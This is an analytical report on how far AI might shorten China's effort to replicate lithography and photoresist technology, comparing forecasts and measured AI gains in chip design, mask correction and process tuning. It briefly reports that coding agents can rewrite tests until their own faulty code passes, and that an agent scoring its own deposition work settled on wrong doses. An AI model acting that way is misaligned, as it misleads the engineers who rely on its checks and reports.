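AI has already helped chemists look for resist ingredients. *Accelerating materials discovery using artificial intelligence, high performance computing and robotics* (Pyzer-Knapp et al., 2022) describes one such effort, led by IBM researchers. The team used software to collect known photoacid generators, a type of resist ingredient, from patents and papers. They then simulated the molecules' properties and had a generative model propose new ones. Human experts narrowed the list, and automated laboratory equipment helped with the synthesis. The work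 shows that these steps can be combined, but it had no comparison group of chemists working without AI, so it does not measure how much time the tools saved. A promising molecule also needs much more development before a fab will use it in a resist.

Finding molecules is also the step that a country copying an existing resist needs least, because much of the chemistry is in patents. AI-designed molecules would matter more to a country seeking a substitute that outperforms the Japanese products, for example one with a lower Z.

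Nobody has published a breakdown of a newcomer's timetable that would settle how much time AI could save, but an invented example gives a rough idea. Suppose a new resist takes four years to reach mass production: one year to choose and mix the molecules, one to make them pure and consistent, and two to qualify the result with a chipmaker. An AI that finished the first step overnight would save a quarter of the time. If it also halved the second step, the project would still take two and a half years. AI Futures Project likewise expects physical experiments with processes and materials to limit much of the work, although better simulation and automated laboratories could let a team run fewer experiments or run them faster.

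Hydrogen fluoride is the extreme case because chemists have known the molecule for more than two centuries, so Soulbrain had nothing to discover. The company needed a plant, a way to purify the acid and customers willing to test it.

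## How long would replication take without a large boost from AI?

Without much help from AI, China would probably need until the mid-2030s to make 7 nm chips commercially on its own immersion DUV machines, and until the late 2030s or early 2040s to make 5 nm chips on its own EUV machines. These dates are based mainly on a June 2026 forecast by AI Futures Project and The Substrate, which used ASML's history as a benchmark. ASML did most of its work on these machines before powerful AI existed, so the dates apply if China gets no more help from AI than ASML had.

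Both of the forecasters' milestones require high-volume commercial manufacturing, one of 7 nm chips with Chinese immersion machines and the other of chips of 5 nm or less with Chinese EUV machines.

### ASML's timetable

| Year | DUV | Year | EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Nikon delivers the first DUV machine for research | 1997 | The EUV LLC consortium starts commercial development |
| 1991 | ASML ships its first KrF machine | 1999 | ASML joins the consortium |
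| 2004 | ASML ships its first immersion machine | 2006–08 | ASML ships demonstration machines |
| 2009 | ASML ships the NXT:1950i, which can reach 22 nm | 2010 | ASML builds its first full prototype, the NXE:3100 |
| 2015 | ASML introduces the NXT:1980Di, which can reach 7 nm | 2017 | ASML ships the NXE:3400B, its first high-volume machine |
| 2018 | TSMC starts 7 nm production | 2019 | Samsung and TSMC use EUV for 7 nm chips |
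| | | 2020 | TSMC starts 5 nm production with EUV |

EUV research began well before the consortium. CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* dates the fundamental research to 1981–1992 and the applied research to 1993–1997.

### Two ways to count

The industry-level method measures how long the world's chip industry took to bring a technology from its beginnings to commercial use, and adds that time to the year China began. For DUV, the forecasters pair Nikon's 1988 research machine with the founding of SMEE in 2002, and ASML's first KrF machine in 1991 with SMEE's in 2011. For EUV, they count from 1997 and consider two starting dates for China: 2015, when the Made in China 2025 plan made EUV a national goal, and 2021, when Huawei took on a central role after losing access to TSMC.

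In the product-level method, the forecasters match each of China's current machines to a similar ASML machine and assume that China will need as long as ASML did from that point. They judge that the immersion machine SMIC was testing in 2025 is about as advanced as ASML's machines of 2007. They compare the Shenzhen EUV prototype, also from 2025, to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008.

| Milestone | Method | Earliest date | Latest date |
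|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm immersion DUV | Industry-level | 2002 + (2018 − 1988) = 2032 | 2011 + (2018 − 1991) = 2038 |
| 7 nm immersion DUV | Product-level | 2025 + (2015 − 2007) = 2033 | 2025 + (2018 − 2007) = 2036 |
| 5 nm EUV | Industry-level | 2015 + (2020 − 1997) = 2038 | 2021 + (2020 − 1997) = 2044 |
| 5 nm EUV | Product-level | 2025 + (2020 − 2008) = 2037 | 2025 + (2020 − 2006) = 2039 |

The forecasters treat the middle of each range as the median. They conclude that anyone who expects either milestone in the 2020s needs a strong reason.

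### Weaknesses of the yardstick

These ranges understate the uncertainty because they vary the dates but always assume that China works at ASML's pace. If China needed 30 percent less time than ASML after the prototype, 12 years would shrink to about eight, and commercial EUV would arrive in 2033. If it needed 30 percent more, 14 years would become about 18, and commercial EUV would arrive in 2043. A single past case is not enough to estimate how much the pace is likely to vary.

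ASML is also the only company that has succeeded with EUV. Nikon and Canon once dominated lithography but "never cracked EUV", as Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University told The Korea Herald. ASML's history therefore shows how long a successful effort took, but not how likely another effort is to succeed.

Other reasonable starting points give later dates. ASML shipped its first immersion machine 14 years before TSMC started 7 nm production. China was testing an immersion machine in 2025, so the same gap would put its 7 nm production in 2039. The forecasters see a weakness in the 2032 figure, because SMEE started almost from nothing, while ASML grew out of an existing project at Philips. The EUV dates depend just as much on which stage of ASML's history China is compared to. A UBS analyst compares China's lithography to ASML's in 2004, according to Tom's Hardware. Matching the Shenzhen prototype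 to that year would move commercial EUV to 2041, and matching it to ASML's first working prototype, from 2001, would move it to 2044.

However, the DUV dates probably include time that China can save. TSMC started 7 nm production three years after ASML had a suitable machine, probably because it still had to develop the rest of the process. SMIC already makes 7 nm chips on ASML's machines, so it might need less time to start production on a suitable Chinese machine.

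China also knows which approach to EUV works, which ASML did not when it began. ASML tried making plasma from xenon before it settled on tin, and China can skip that step. But ASML had its first prototype with tin droplets by 2010 and still needed about nine more years to reach commercial production. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that ASML took more than eight years to redesign the projection optics and illumination for its latest generation of EUV machines. ASML already had proven technology and an experienced optics supplier by then. Knowing which approach works probably saves China a few years of exploration, but much less of the engineering that follows.

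The Shenzhen prototype contains foreign parts, so it makes China's own suppliers look more advanced than they are. The forecasters allow for this by comparing the prototype to ASML's demonstration machines instead of ASML's full prototype of 2010. That may not be enough, because each Chinese replacement part will behave a little differently and could force the engineers to readjust the rest of the machine.

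Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools* goes further, doubting that China is close to assembling even a prototype EUV scanner. It argues that immersion and EUV machines share difficult problems, such as moving the wafer precisely and aligning the layers, and that China has not yet solved these for immersion production. This conflicts with the Reuters report of a working prototype. If Tom's Hardware is right, the product-level method measures China's progress from too early a date.

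### What could make China faster or slower

AI Futures Project lists several reasons why China could move faster than ASML did. Chinese engineers can read decades of published EUV research, take apart the DUV machines they own and recruit people who have done the work before. Members of the Shenzhen project said the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without the knowledge of former ASML employees. Chinese hackers have repeatedly broken into ASML and related institutions, and ASML reported in 2023 that attacks were becoming more frequent.

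The Chinese state can also pay for research that a private supplier would consider too risky. Chipmakers bought only tens of EUV machines a year at first, mainly for smartphone chips, while China could want more than 100 a year for AI chips. The forecasters are very sceptical that a different light source, such as the particle accelerator that researchers at Tsinghua University are developing, would offer a shortcut. They expect AI to help, but call the size of its effect a large source of uncertainty.

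Other factors could slow China down. ASML developed EUV with the world's best chipmakers, while China's toolmakers would work with SMIC and CXMT, which are younger and have mostly been catching up. If these firms' most advanced processes have low yields, they have fewer good wafers for testing a new machine. Export controls on etching, deposition and measurement tools could keep Chinese fabs from running the 5 nm process that an EUV machine would need for its trials. Zeiss and Trumpf led their fields before they worked on EUV, an advantage that China's suppliers lack. A delay in any one input, such as photoresist, could hold up the whole effort.

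The forecasters do not estimate how many years each factor adds or subtracts, or give an adjusted date. The product-level dates already reflect some of the advantages, because former ASML engineers and salvaged parts helped China reach the prototype stage by 2025. Inexperienced suppliers and chipmakers will matter more in the remaining years of testing. A baseline of 2037 to 2039 for EUV therefore looks somewhat early.

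Experienced people may be the scarcest input. In 2021 CSET asked seven semiconductor experts what held back China's toolmaking, and they rated "talent with technical know-how" about as important as investment, blueprints and access to machines for inspection combined. CSET also asked when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry, but AI Futures Project considers that wording too vague to compare with a technical milestone.

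### The production news of July 2026

About five weeks after the forecast appeared, The Information reported that China had started series production of immersion machines. This should hardly change the DUV dates, because the forecasters already expected a Chinese machine comparable to ASML's NXT:1950i in 2027. ASML introduced a machine capable of 7 nm six years after the NXT:1950i, and TSMC started 7 nm production nine years after it. Adding six or nine years to 2027 gives 2033 or 2036, the same range as before. Even if the machines built in 2026 were already as good as the NXT:1950i, the range would start and end only one year earlier.

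The news makes the industry-level date of 2038 less convincing. That date assumes Chinese lithography will advance at ASML's pace from SMEE's 2011 KrF machine, but Yuliangsheng got an immersion machine into trials within a few years of its founding.

There are also reasons to doubt the news. In CNA's *China's home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, Jefferies analyst William Beavington points out that earlier reports of Chinese progress with immersion machines proved false. TrendForce relays a report that Yuliangsheng's machines use Zeiss lenses, which the company could have bought second-hand. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the report is true, even the comparison with ASML's machines of 2007 may overstate what China's suppliers can do.

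A large repeat order from SMIC would be a better reason to bring the date forward, as would evidence that the machines align layers well enough for multipatterning.

### Other estimates of DUV

In September 2026, UBS analysts expected China to reach high-volume production of immersion machines within two to five years, or by 2028 to 2031, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reports that UBS was estimating when China could build the machines on a large scale, not when chipmakers would use them for 7 nm chips. If the machines resemble ASML's NXT:1950i and China improves them as fast as ASML did, it would have one capable of 7 nm six years later, in 2034 to 2037, which is close to AI Futures Project's dates.

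Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a think tank, chose a milestone closer to theirs. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* in October 2026, he said that China would not have useful numbers of DUV machines good enough for AI chips until sometime in the 2030s. Brown argues for banning DUV exports to China, and his estimate supports that argument.

Estimates of when China will catch up with ASML vary more. The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported in July 2026 that Masahiro Wakasugi of Bloomberg Intelligence expected China to need seven to ten years, while a professor at Singapore Management University expected it to need three to four. Catching up with ASML is harder than reaching 7 nm because ASML keeps improving its machines. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2026 that China would "get there by 2030", but he didn't say exactly what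 the machines would be able to do.

### Other estimates of EUV

China's official target is compatible with AI Futures Project's dates. The target is only to produce working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, according to the Reuters report that TrendForce summarises. The Korea Herald describes the same target as mass production, a much later milestone. ASML took two to four years to go from its demonstration machines to its first full prototype. At that pace, China would have a comparable prototype in 2027 to 2029. It would then need ten more years to reach commercial 5 nm production, which again gives 2037 to 2039.

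Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. AI Futures Project points out that ASML's EUV machines could have been called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019.

Ahn said in April 2026 that China could demonstrate a single EUV machine but was unlikely to develop one for high-volume manufacturing "within the next decade". UBS also considers a Chinese EUV machine unlikely within ten years.

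In 2024 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, estimated that the export ban would leave China's chip industry as a whole 10 to 15 years behind, according to TrendForce. AI Futures Project's dates imply a longer lag of 17 to 24 years between TSMC's 5 nm production and China's equivalent. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because Fouquet's covers the whole industry, which can still advance by multipatterning.

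RAND, an American research institute, collected forecasts that are harder to reconcile with ASML's history. In late 2024 it polled an online crowd that could include analysts, subject experts and members of the public. The crowd gave a 37 percent chance that China would make an immersion machine capable of 140 wafers an hour before 2026 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines*, 2024). It gave a 45 percent chance of an EUV machine capable of 90 wafers an hour before 2030 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines*, 2024). Both speeds are about half those of ASML's latest models at the time, and prototypes do not count.

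RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, published in May 2026, compares the crowd with an expert panel that used the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing the group's answers. The panel was slightly more accurate, according to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly, and both groups named similar factors. By then only the DUV question had reached its deadline, apparently without a qualifying machine, so the comparison is weak evidence of which group will be more accurate about EUV.

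The table lists each technology's estimates roughly from the easiest milestone to the hardest. It includes *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (2023), a question on the prediction site Metaculus to which 37 forecasters gave an 85 percent chance of yes. A company could put a machine on the market years before any chipmaker relied on it.

| Source of estimate | Made in | Milestone | Date or probability |
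|---|---|---|---|
| **DUV** | | | |
| RAND's crowd | Late 2024 | Immersion machine capable of 140 wafers an hour | 37% before 2026 |
| Patel | March 2026 | Fully domestic machines | By 2030 |
| UBS | September 2026 | Immersion machines built in high volume | 2028–2031 |
| Brown | October 2026 | Machines good enough for AI chips, in useful numbers | Some time in the 2030s |
| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | Large-scale commercial use at 7 nm | 2032–2038 |
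| Wakasugi | July 2026 | Technology gap with ASML closed | 2033–2036 |
| **EUV** | | | |
| Chinese government | Reported December 2025 | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| Patel | March 2026 | Pre-commercial machines | By 2030 |
| Metaculus | September 2025 | Machine on the market | 85% before 2033 |
| RAND's crowd | Late 2024 | Machine capable of 90 wafers an hour in production | 45% before 2030 |
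| Ahn | April 2026 | Machine for high-volume manufacturing | Unlikely before about 2036 |
| UBS | September 2026 | Alternative to ASML's EUV machines | Unlikely before about 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | Large-scale commercial use at 5 nm | 2037–2044 |

Most of the dates are compatible because they refer to different milestones. The clearest disagreement is between RAND's crowd and those who expect no production-ready EUV machine until the mid-2030s or later. TrendForce (2025) estimates that the light source, optics, mask and exposure environment each took about ten years to approach readiness for high-volume manufacturing. If China began serious work on these in 2021 and matched that pace, all four would be nearly ready in 2031, and its engineers would still have to make them work together. China would have to be considerably faster than ASML to meet the crowd's 2030 deadline.

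## What has AI measurably sped up in chip design, lithography and process development?

AI has made some of the computing in chipmaking much faster, and in tests it has reduced the number of experiments engineers need to tune a process. There is far less evidence that it has made a new process or machine ready sooner. The studies mostly measure computing time, the cost of trials or the quality of the result, and improving these shortens a project only if people were waiting for the improvement. For example, cutting a calculation from two days to an hour doesn't finish the project sooner if the engineers are still waiting for a wafer.

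### Writing and checking a chip design

Engineers describe a digital chip in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies how data move through the circuit at each tick of its clock. They verify the code by simulation, and sometimes by mathematical proof, before software turns it into a physical layout. AI agents (language models that can use tools and act on the results) now write RTL code and run many of the checks.

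Companies that sell chip design software report large gains from AI, and *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) collects several of their claims. Synopsys says that agents reached validated RTL code up to 50 times as fast in one selected workflow. Cadence reports higher productivity in some early design tasks, and Siemens has announced agents that plan, run and debug verification. Wang, an independent researcher, warns against comparing or multiplying these figures because the tasks, baselines and standards for accepting the result differ. The figures also don't measure how much sooner a finished chip arrives.

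If writing and validating the code takes six months of a two-year project, making that part 50 times as fast saves just under six months. The saving could be smaller, since code written faster can create more work later. Changing one line can upset signal timing across the chip, so engineers may have to repeat checks. An agent can also propose more designs than the verification computers can test, or rewrite a test until its own faulty code passes. In a vendor-sponsored 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14 percent of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon and 75 percent ran late. The survey does not show whether AI helped, but it suggests that verification deserves at least as much attention as writing code.

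Researchers have been making tests of AI agents more realistic. VerilogEval, an early benchmark, compared generated code with a reference design. In HWE-Bench, agents must repair bugs in existing hardware projects, and in CLOSER-Bench they must turn a specification into a physical design within a fixed budget. These benchmarks measure what agents can do, not how much time they save a company.

### The floorplanning dispute

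A floorplan sets the positions of a chip's large blocks, such as its memories. Moving one block changes the length of many wires, and engineers can spend months finding a good arrangement. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their AI system produced floorplans in under six hours using reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward. They judged these floorplans comparable to or better than those of human experts, and Google used the method in designing its own AI chips.

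A group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that simulated annealing, a much older search technique, and commercial design software often did better. Google's researchers replied that the group had not trained the system on other chips beforehand and had given it much less computing power. Outsiders cannot repeat the original comparison because Google has not released the chip designs it used. Both sides also have commercial interests, since Google promotes its own method and one of the method's best-known critics works for Synopsys.

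How much AI speeds up floorplanning depends on what it is compared with. Producing a floorplan in six hours is much faster than months of human work, but AI adds little if existing software can produce an equally good one in a similar time.

### Correcting masks for diffraction

Light spreads when it meets the edges of a mask pattern, an effect called diffraction, so the printed pattern differs from the one on the mask. Corners come out rounded, lines end too early, and neighbouring lines can run together. Engineers compensate by distorting the mask, a technique called optical proximity correction (OPC).

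The software divides the outline of every shape into short segments and simulates what the mask would print. It calculates the edge placement error, which is the distance between each printed edge and its intended position. It moves the segments to reduce the error, checks that a mask maker could still produce the result, and repeats the process. A modern chip has trillions of shapes, and mask correction and related calculations are the largest computing task in chipmaking.

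*Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much faster this runs on graphics processors (GPUs) with Nvidia's cuLitho software. Seven of the eleven authors work for Nvidia, which also sells the GPUs, and the other four work at Imec. The team corrected 25 layouts, with 1.6 billion shapes in total, for Imec's 3 nm process.

Moving the work from conventional processors to GPUs made it 34 times as fast on average. The team then added a neural network, trained on finished masks, that predicts roughly where the segments should end up. The software then starts closer to the answer and needs half as many rounds, which made the work another 1.7 times as fast, or 57 times as fast in all. Most of the gain therefore came from GPUs and rewritten software rather than AI. The figures leave out the network's training time.

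Halving the rounds did not double the speed because some of the work happens outside them. Computer scientists calculate the overall gain with Amdahl's law:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original running time that becomes faster, s is how many times as fast it becomes, and S is the overall gain. Simulating the image often takes half the running time of mask correction. Even if the simulation took no time, the whole job would be only twice as fast, which is why Nvidia had to rewrite nearly every other step. By the same law, if the network runs almost instantly, its gain of 1.7 from halving the rounds implies that the rounds took up about 82 percent of the running time on GPUs.

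The team used some of the saved time to make the masks less sensitive to focus errors. To do this, the software calculates the image with the wafer slightly too high and slightly too low, as well as in focus. These extra calculations reduced the speedup over conventional processors to 14 times with GPUs alone and 24 times with AI.

In tests on silicon at Imec, the extra calculation widened the range of focus over which patterns printed acceptably from 59 to 80 nanometres, or 35 percent. It also reduced the average error in the width of printed features from 3.7 to 3.0 nanometres, which the paper's summary describes as 19 percent better edge placement. But the masks from conventional processors had no focus correction, because the team considered that it required too much computation to run on them. The results therefore show the value of focus correction, which faster computing made practical,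 but do not test the neural network separately.

GPUs also reduce cost by less than they reduce time. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues estimate that, for a fab that corrects 30 full layers a day, GPUs would cut the computing cost per layer by a factor of 5.7 and electrical power from 37.6 to 2.9 megawatts.

Faster correction shortens the wait between a finished design and its masks. It could also help fabs that rely on multipatterning, which requires more masks per layer, but it does not help build the lithography machine.

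### Who writes the correction rules

Engineers also have to tell the correction software how to treat particular patterns. Their instructions can run to tens of thousands of lines, and a rule that fixes one spot can cause errors in another spot. In *VPEvolve*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave this job to an AI agent. The agent examined the largest errors, changed the rules, ran a commercial correction tool and kept notes on what had worked.

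The agent had ten runs for each of 20 small layouts. It cut the average worst error from 18.3 to 5.4 nanometres in the layer of transistor gates and from 22.1 to 15.7 nanometres in the first layer of wiring. An algorithm that could only adjust preset parameters barely reduced the error in either layer. The agent's notes also helped. When the team froze them, the error in the gate layer fell only to 8.1 nanometres.

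All these errors come from simulations of academic 45 nm layouts, and no engineers tried the same task for comparison. The experiment therefore shows better results from a fixed number of runs, but it did not measure time saved. The agent used Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese language model that the team ran on only four GPUs. This suggests that China may not need access to the most powerful AI for this kind of work.

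### Faster stand-ins for simulation

Physics simulations of light and plasma can be slow. A surrogate is a neural network that learns to predict a simulator's results, or real measurements, and can then approximate them much faster. *Physics-Constrained Adaptive Neural Networks Enable Real-Time Semiconductor Manufacturing Optimization* (Guerrero, 2025) reports that a surrogate for EUV patterns ran 15 times as fast as a rigorous simulation of the light. Guerrero tested its accuracy on simulated images, so the gain is in computing time and the result provides little evidence of how real wafers would print.

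Surrogate models for etching are designed to predict the shape a recipe will produce. *EPreNet*, which presents one such network, cites an earlier model that predicted etching bias with an average error below 15 percent. That may be accurate enough to rule out bad recipes before testing them on wafers, but choosing between two nearly perfect recipes takes more precision.

A surrogate model trained on simulations also reproduces their errors. If the simulator leaves out an effect, such as residue building up on a chamber wall, so will the surrogate. Engineers still need to test real wafers to find these omissions.

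### Engineers against algorithms

An etch recipe sets the pressure, gas flows, temperature and electrical power inside the tool. There can be trillions of combinations, but trying one on a real wafer costs more than $1,000, so engineers typically test only about a hundred. This leaves little data for algorithms that learn from large datasets.

In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) at the toolmaker Lam Research held a contest to find a good recipe at the lowest cost. Players chose 11 settings to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide, and the hole had to meet six targets at once. A random recipe had a 0.003 percent chance of success.

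The contest used Lam's simulator because real wafers would have been too expensive, and differences between them would have made it hard to compare the players. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, and each batch cost another $1,000.

Six engineers with doctorates took part. The best, who had more than seven years of experience, met the targets for $105,000. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones to make the same progress.

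The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical estimate of how the settings affect the result, uses it to choose the next recipe and updates it after each trial. The team ran three versions 100 times each, and only 13 of the 300 runs beat the best engineer. The team stopped all but one of the runs that reached $105,000 without success, and the one it continued met the targets at $739,000.

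Then the team had the best engineer start the work and an algorithm finish it. With the best algorithm and the best handover point, the median cost fell to $52,000, about half of what the engineer had spent working alone.

People did better early because they knew roughly how plasma behaves and could ignore most combinations of settings, which the algorithms spent money exploring. Near the target, changes that improved one measurement tended to spoil another. The engineers nearly always changed only one or two settings at a time, but the algorithms could adjust many together. An engineer who handed over too early gave the algorithm too little guidance, while waiting too long added the cost of more unproductive trials.

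Halving the cost may not shorten the project. The engineers submitted an average of four recipes per batch, while the algorithms submitted one at a time and waited for the result. At the average batch size, $105,000 pays for 21 batches. If the engineer spends the first $20,000 on four batches and the algorithm spends the remaining $32,000 on 16 single recipes, the project takes 20 rounds. The calendar time would hardly change if each round took equally long. An algorithm that proposed several recipes at once could finish sooner.

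Lam later began applying the approach to real etch processes on silicon, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI and Engineering Expertise in the Fab*. This is a harder test because real tools drift and wafers differ. Other researchers have stayed with simulation. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) presents a system that met its targets for etch depth and rate, but it too describes trials in a real fab as prohibitively expensive.

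### Can language models handle the early stage?

The algorithms in Lam's contest started with no information about plasma. Language models are trained on a large amount of technical writing, so they might be able to make the early choices that Lam left to its engineer.

Studies of atomic layer deposition give this idea some support. The process builds up a film from alternating doses of two gases, and engineers have to find doses just long enough to cover the surface. In *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (2026), agents usually found suitable doses in 10 to 15 experiments, almost ten times fewer than an earlier optimisation algorithm from the same researchers had needed. But scientists usually publish about as many data points when they characterise such a process by hand, so the agents' advantage over people is unclear.

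*Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) found a weakness in the early stage itself. Most language models could give a deposition tool the right commands when told which process to run, but they did worse on 30 tasks in which they had to identify the process themselves.

Agents can also misjudge their own success. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which an agent scored its own work on a simulated deposition process and could settle on doses that were too small.

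### Laboratories that run their own experiments

A self-driving laboratory connects software that chooses experiments to machines that carry them out. The best-known dispute in this field also concerns software that checked its own results. In 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in *Nature* that in 17 days its A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. The lab's software identified the powders by comparing their X-ray patterns with predicted patterns.

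Leslie Schoop of Princeton University, Robert Palgrave of University College London and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded in 2024 that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They argued that the automated analysis was unreliable and often mistook known compounds with disordered atoms for new, ordered ones. The Berkeley team conceded that people could analyse the patterns better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. The robots may well have worked quickly, but their speed matters little if nobody can trust the identification of what they made.

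Penkov and colleagues took more care over this in their own experiment, which is also closer to EUV lithography. Working mainly at a joint institute of Zhejiang University and the University of Illinois in Haining, China, they had an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude models write recipes for a real coating machine. The goal was an X-ray mirror made of 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, with each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. The pairs in an EUV mirror are about as thick, because a layered mirror reflects light arriving head-on best when each pair is roughly half a wavelength thick.

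The agent's first mirror had an error of 20 percent. With measurements of its earlier attempts, the agent reduced the error to 2.26 percent and then to 0.79 percent, both below the 3 percent limit the team had set in advance. A person entered every measurement, and the agent could not change them.

Like the IBM-led search for photoresist ingredients, the experiment does not show that AI was faster or better than people. The team had planned to make a mirror from a human-written recipe in the same software, but did not. People also amended the agent's instructions seven times, three of them to add process knowledge that the calibration data lacked. The X-ray measurements took place outside the laboratory, so writing recipes faster would not eliminate all the waiting.

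An error of 0.79 percent would shift the wavelength that an EUV mirror reflects best by about 0.1 nanometres, and all the mirrors in a scanner have to match. The experiment also did not address the mirror's shape, which matters just as much as its coating.

AI can help people learn even when it does not produce the best result itself. Penkov and colleagues mention another coating experiment in which an optimisation algorithm tuned a crystalline film. A person following rules drawn from the algorithm's data then made a film with less disorder than the best one the algorithm produced.

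### Tool software and fault diagnosis

Language models could help technicians maintain machines and find faults, but most documented results concern how well the models answer questions. In *SemiKong*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on books, patents and more than 20,000 research papers about semiconductors, with help from Tokyo Electron. They scored answers about etching and chipmaking for qualities such as practicality and clarity, and their model did better than larger general models of the time. General models have improved a great deal since then.

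Knowing the likely causes of a fault helps, but a technician still has to find the actual one, which can mean stopping the machine, replacing a part and running more wafers. A study of time savings would have to measure how long the machine was out of use, including time spent on wrong repairs.

Penkov and colleagues identified 16 ways in which the direct connection between an agent and their coating machine could fail. In one case, the control software accepted a command, then discarded it without recording an error, leaving a power supply off. An agent that relied on the acceptance would have continued as if the power supply were on. The remedy was to check the machine's state after every command. The team did not test its safety system against deliberate attempts to break it.

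### The gains by stage

The table separates savings in time from cheaper trials and better results.

| Stage | Reported gain | Kind of gain | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and validating chip code | Up to 50 times as fast in one workflow | Time for one design step, according to the vendor | Physical layout, manufacturing and testing of the chip |
| Floorplanning | Under six hours instead of months, disputed | Time for one design step | The rest of the layout, final checks |
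| Mask correction | 57 times as fast, of which AI contributed a factor of 1.7 | Computing time | Making and inspecting masks, building the scanner |
| Rules for mask correction | Average worst error halved in ten runs | Accuracy in simulation | Tests on wafers |
| Simulation of EUV patterns | 15 times as fast | Computing time | Effects that the model omits |
| Tuning an etch recipe | Cost halved when an algorithm took over from an engineer | Cost of simulated experiments | Drifting tools, varying wafers, qualification |
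| Tuning atomic layer deposition | Almost ten times fewer experiments than an older algorithm | Number of experiments | Choosing the right process |
| Coating an X-ray mirror | Thickness error cut from 20 to 0.79 percent | Accuracy on a real machine | The mirror's shape, smoothness and lifetime |
| Fault diagnosis | Better answers to technical questions | Quality of advice | Testing the diagnosis, repairing the machine |

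## Can AI supply the know-how that was never written down?

AI can learn some unwritten know-how from records of skilled people at work. For EUV lithography, nearly all of those records belong to ASML, its suppliers and its customers. A country without access to them has to hire people who already have the know-how, or develop it again on its own machines.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1950s and later summed it up in the phrase "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who tips to one side by an angle θ at speed v stays up by steering along a curve of radius

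r = v² / (g tan θ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres a second and a tilt of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. Cyclists make such corrections all the time without knowing the formula, and somebody who has only learned the formula will still fall off.

Polanyi also described an imported machine for blowing light bulbs that he had seen in Hungary. It did not produce a single flawless bulb for a year, although an identical machine worked well in Germany.

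Some know-how is unwritten only because nobody recorded it, or because its owners choose to keep it secret. A technician may always let a part warm up before fitting it and never think to mention it. Other know-how is bodily skill, such as judging by touch when a screw is tight enough. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, call this somatic knowledge and say that scientists need it to build and handle their equipment.

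Know-how can also be spread across an organisation. In a large engineering company, one team knows how a mirror mount drifts, another knows which supplier can fix it, and both know whom to call. No single employee could write all of it down. The sociologist Harry Collins uses the term "collective tacit knowledge" for something broader. According to Taber's review of Collins's 2010 book, Collins locates this knowledge in society as a whole and thinks it lets people read a social situation and act on it in ways that machines cannot.

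### Lasers and sapphire crystals

Collins began by studying how laboratories copied a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970 (*The TEA Set*, 1974). The laser was small and cost at most about £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Collins visited seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later the five North American laboratories that had helped them.

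Nobody he spoke to had succeeded with written sources alone. Those who got a laser to work had visited or phoned a laboratory that already had a working one, or had hired someone from such a laboratory. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

Even visits often failed at first, because the successful builders did not know which features mattered. A Canadian expert realised only from long experience that another laboratory's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which everyone had thought unimportant. Builders also worked hard on details that did not matter. One laboratory gave others equations for the shape of the electrodes and led them to believe that the shape had to be very precise. A group that tried to follow the equations found the machining impossibly difficult. Another group shaped its electrodes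 with templates and a file, an American laboratory used pieces of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Anyone copying an EUV machine, which has more than 100,000 parts, would have to work out which tolerances matter.

The scientists were also rivals, so they answered visitors' questions but did not volunteer what the visitors had failed to ask. Collins's 1985 book *Changing Order* adds that nobody had built the laser after learning about it only from a "middle man" who had not built one. A language model that has read everything published about EUV is in much the same position as this middle man.

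*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) describes a much longer delay. Around 1980, physicists at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time once set vibrating. The group measured this as a quality factor, or Q, of up to 400 million. Until 1999 nobody in the West had measured a Q above about 50 million, although laboratories in the United States, Australia and Scotland had tried.

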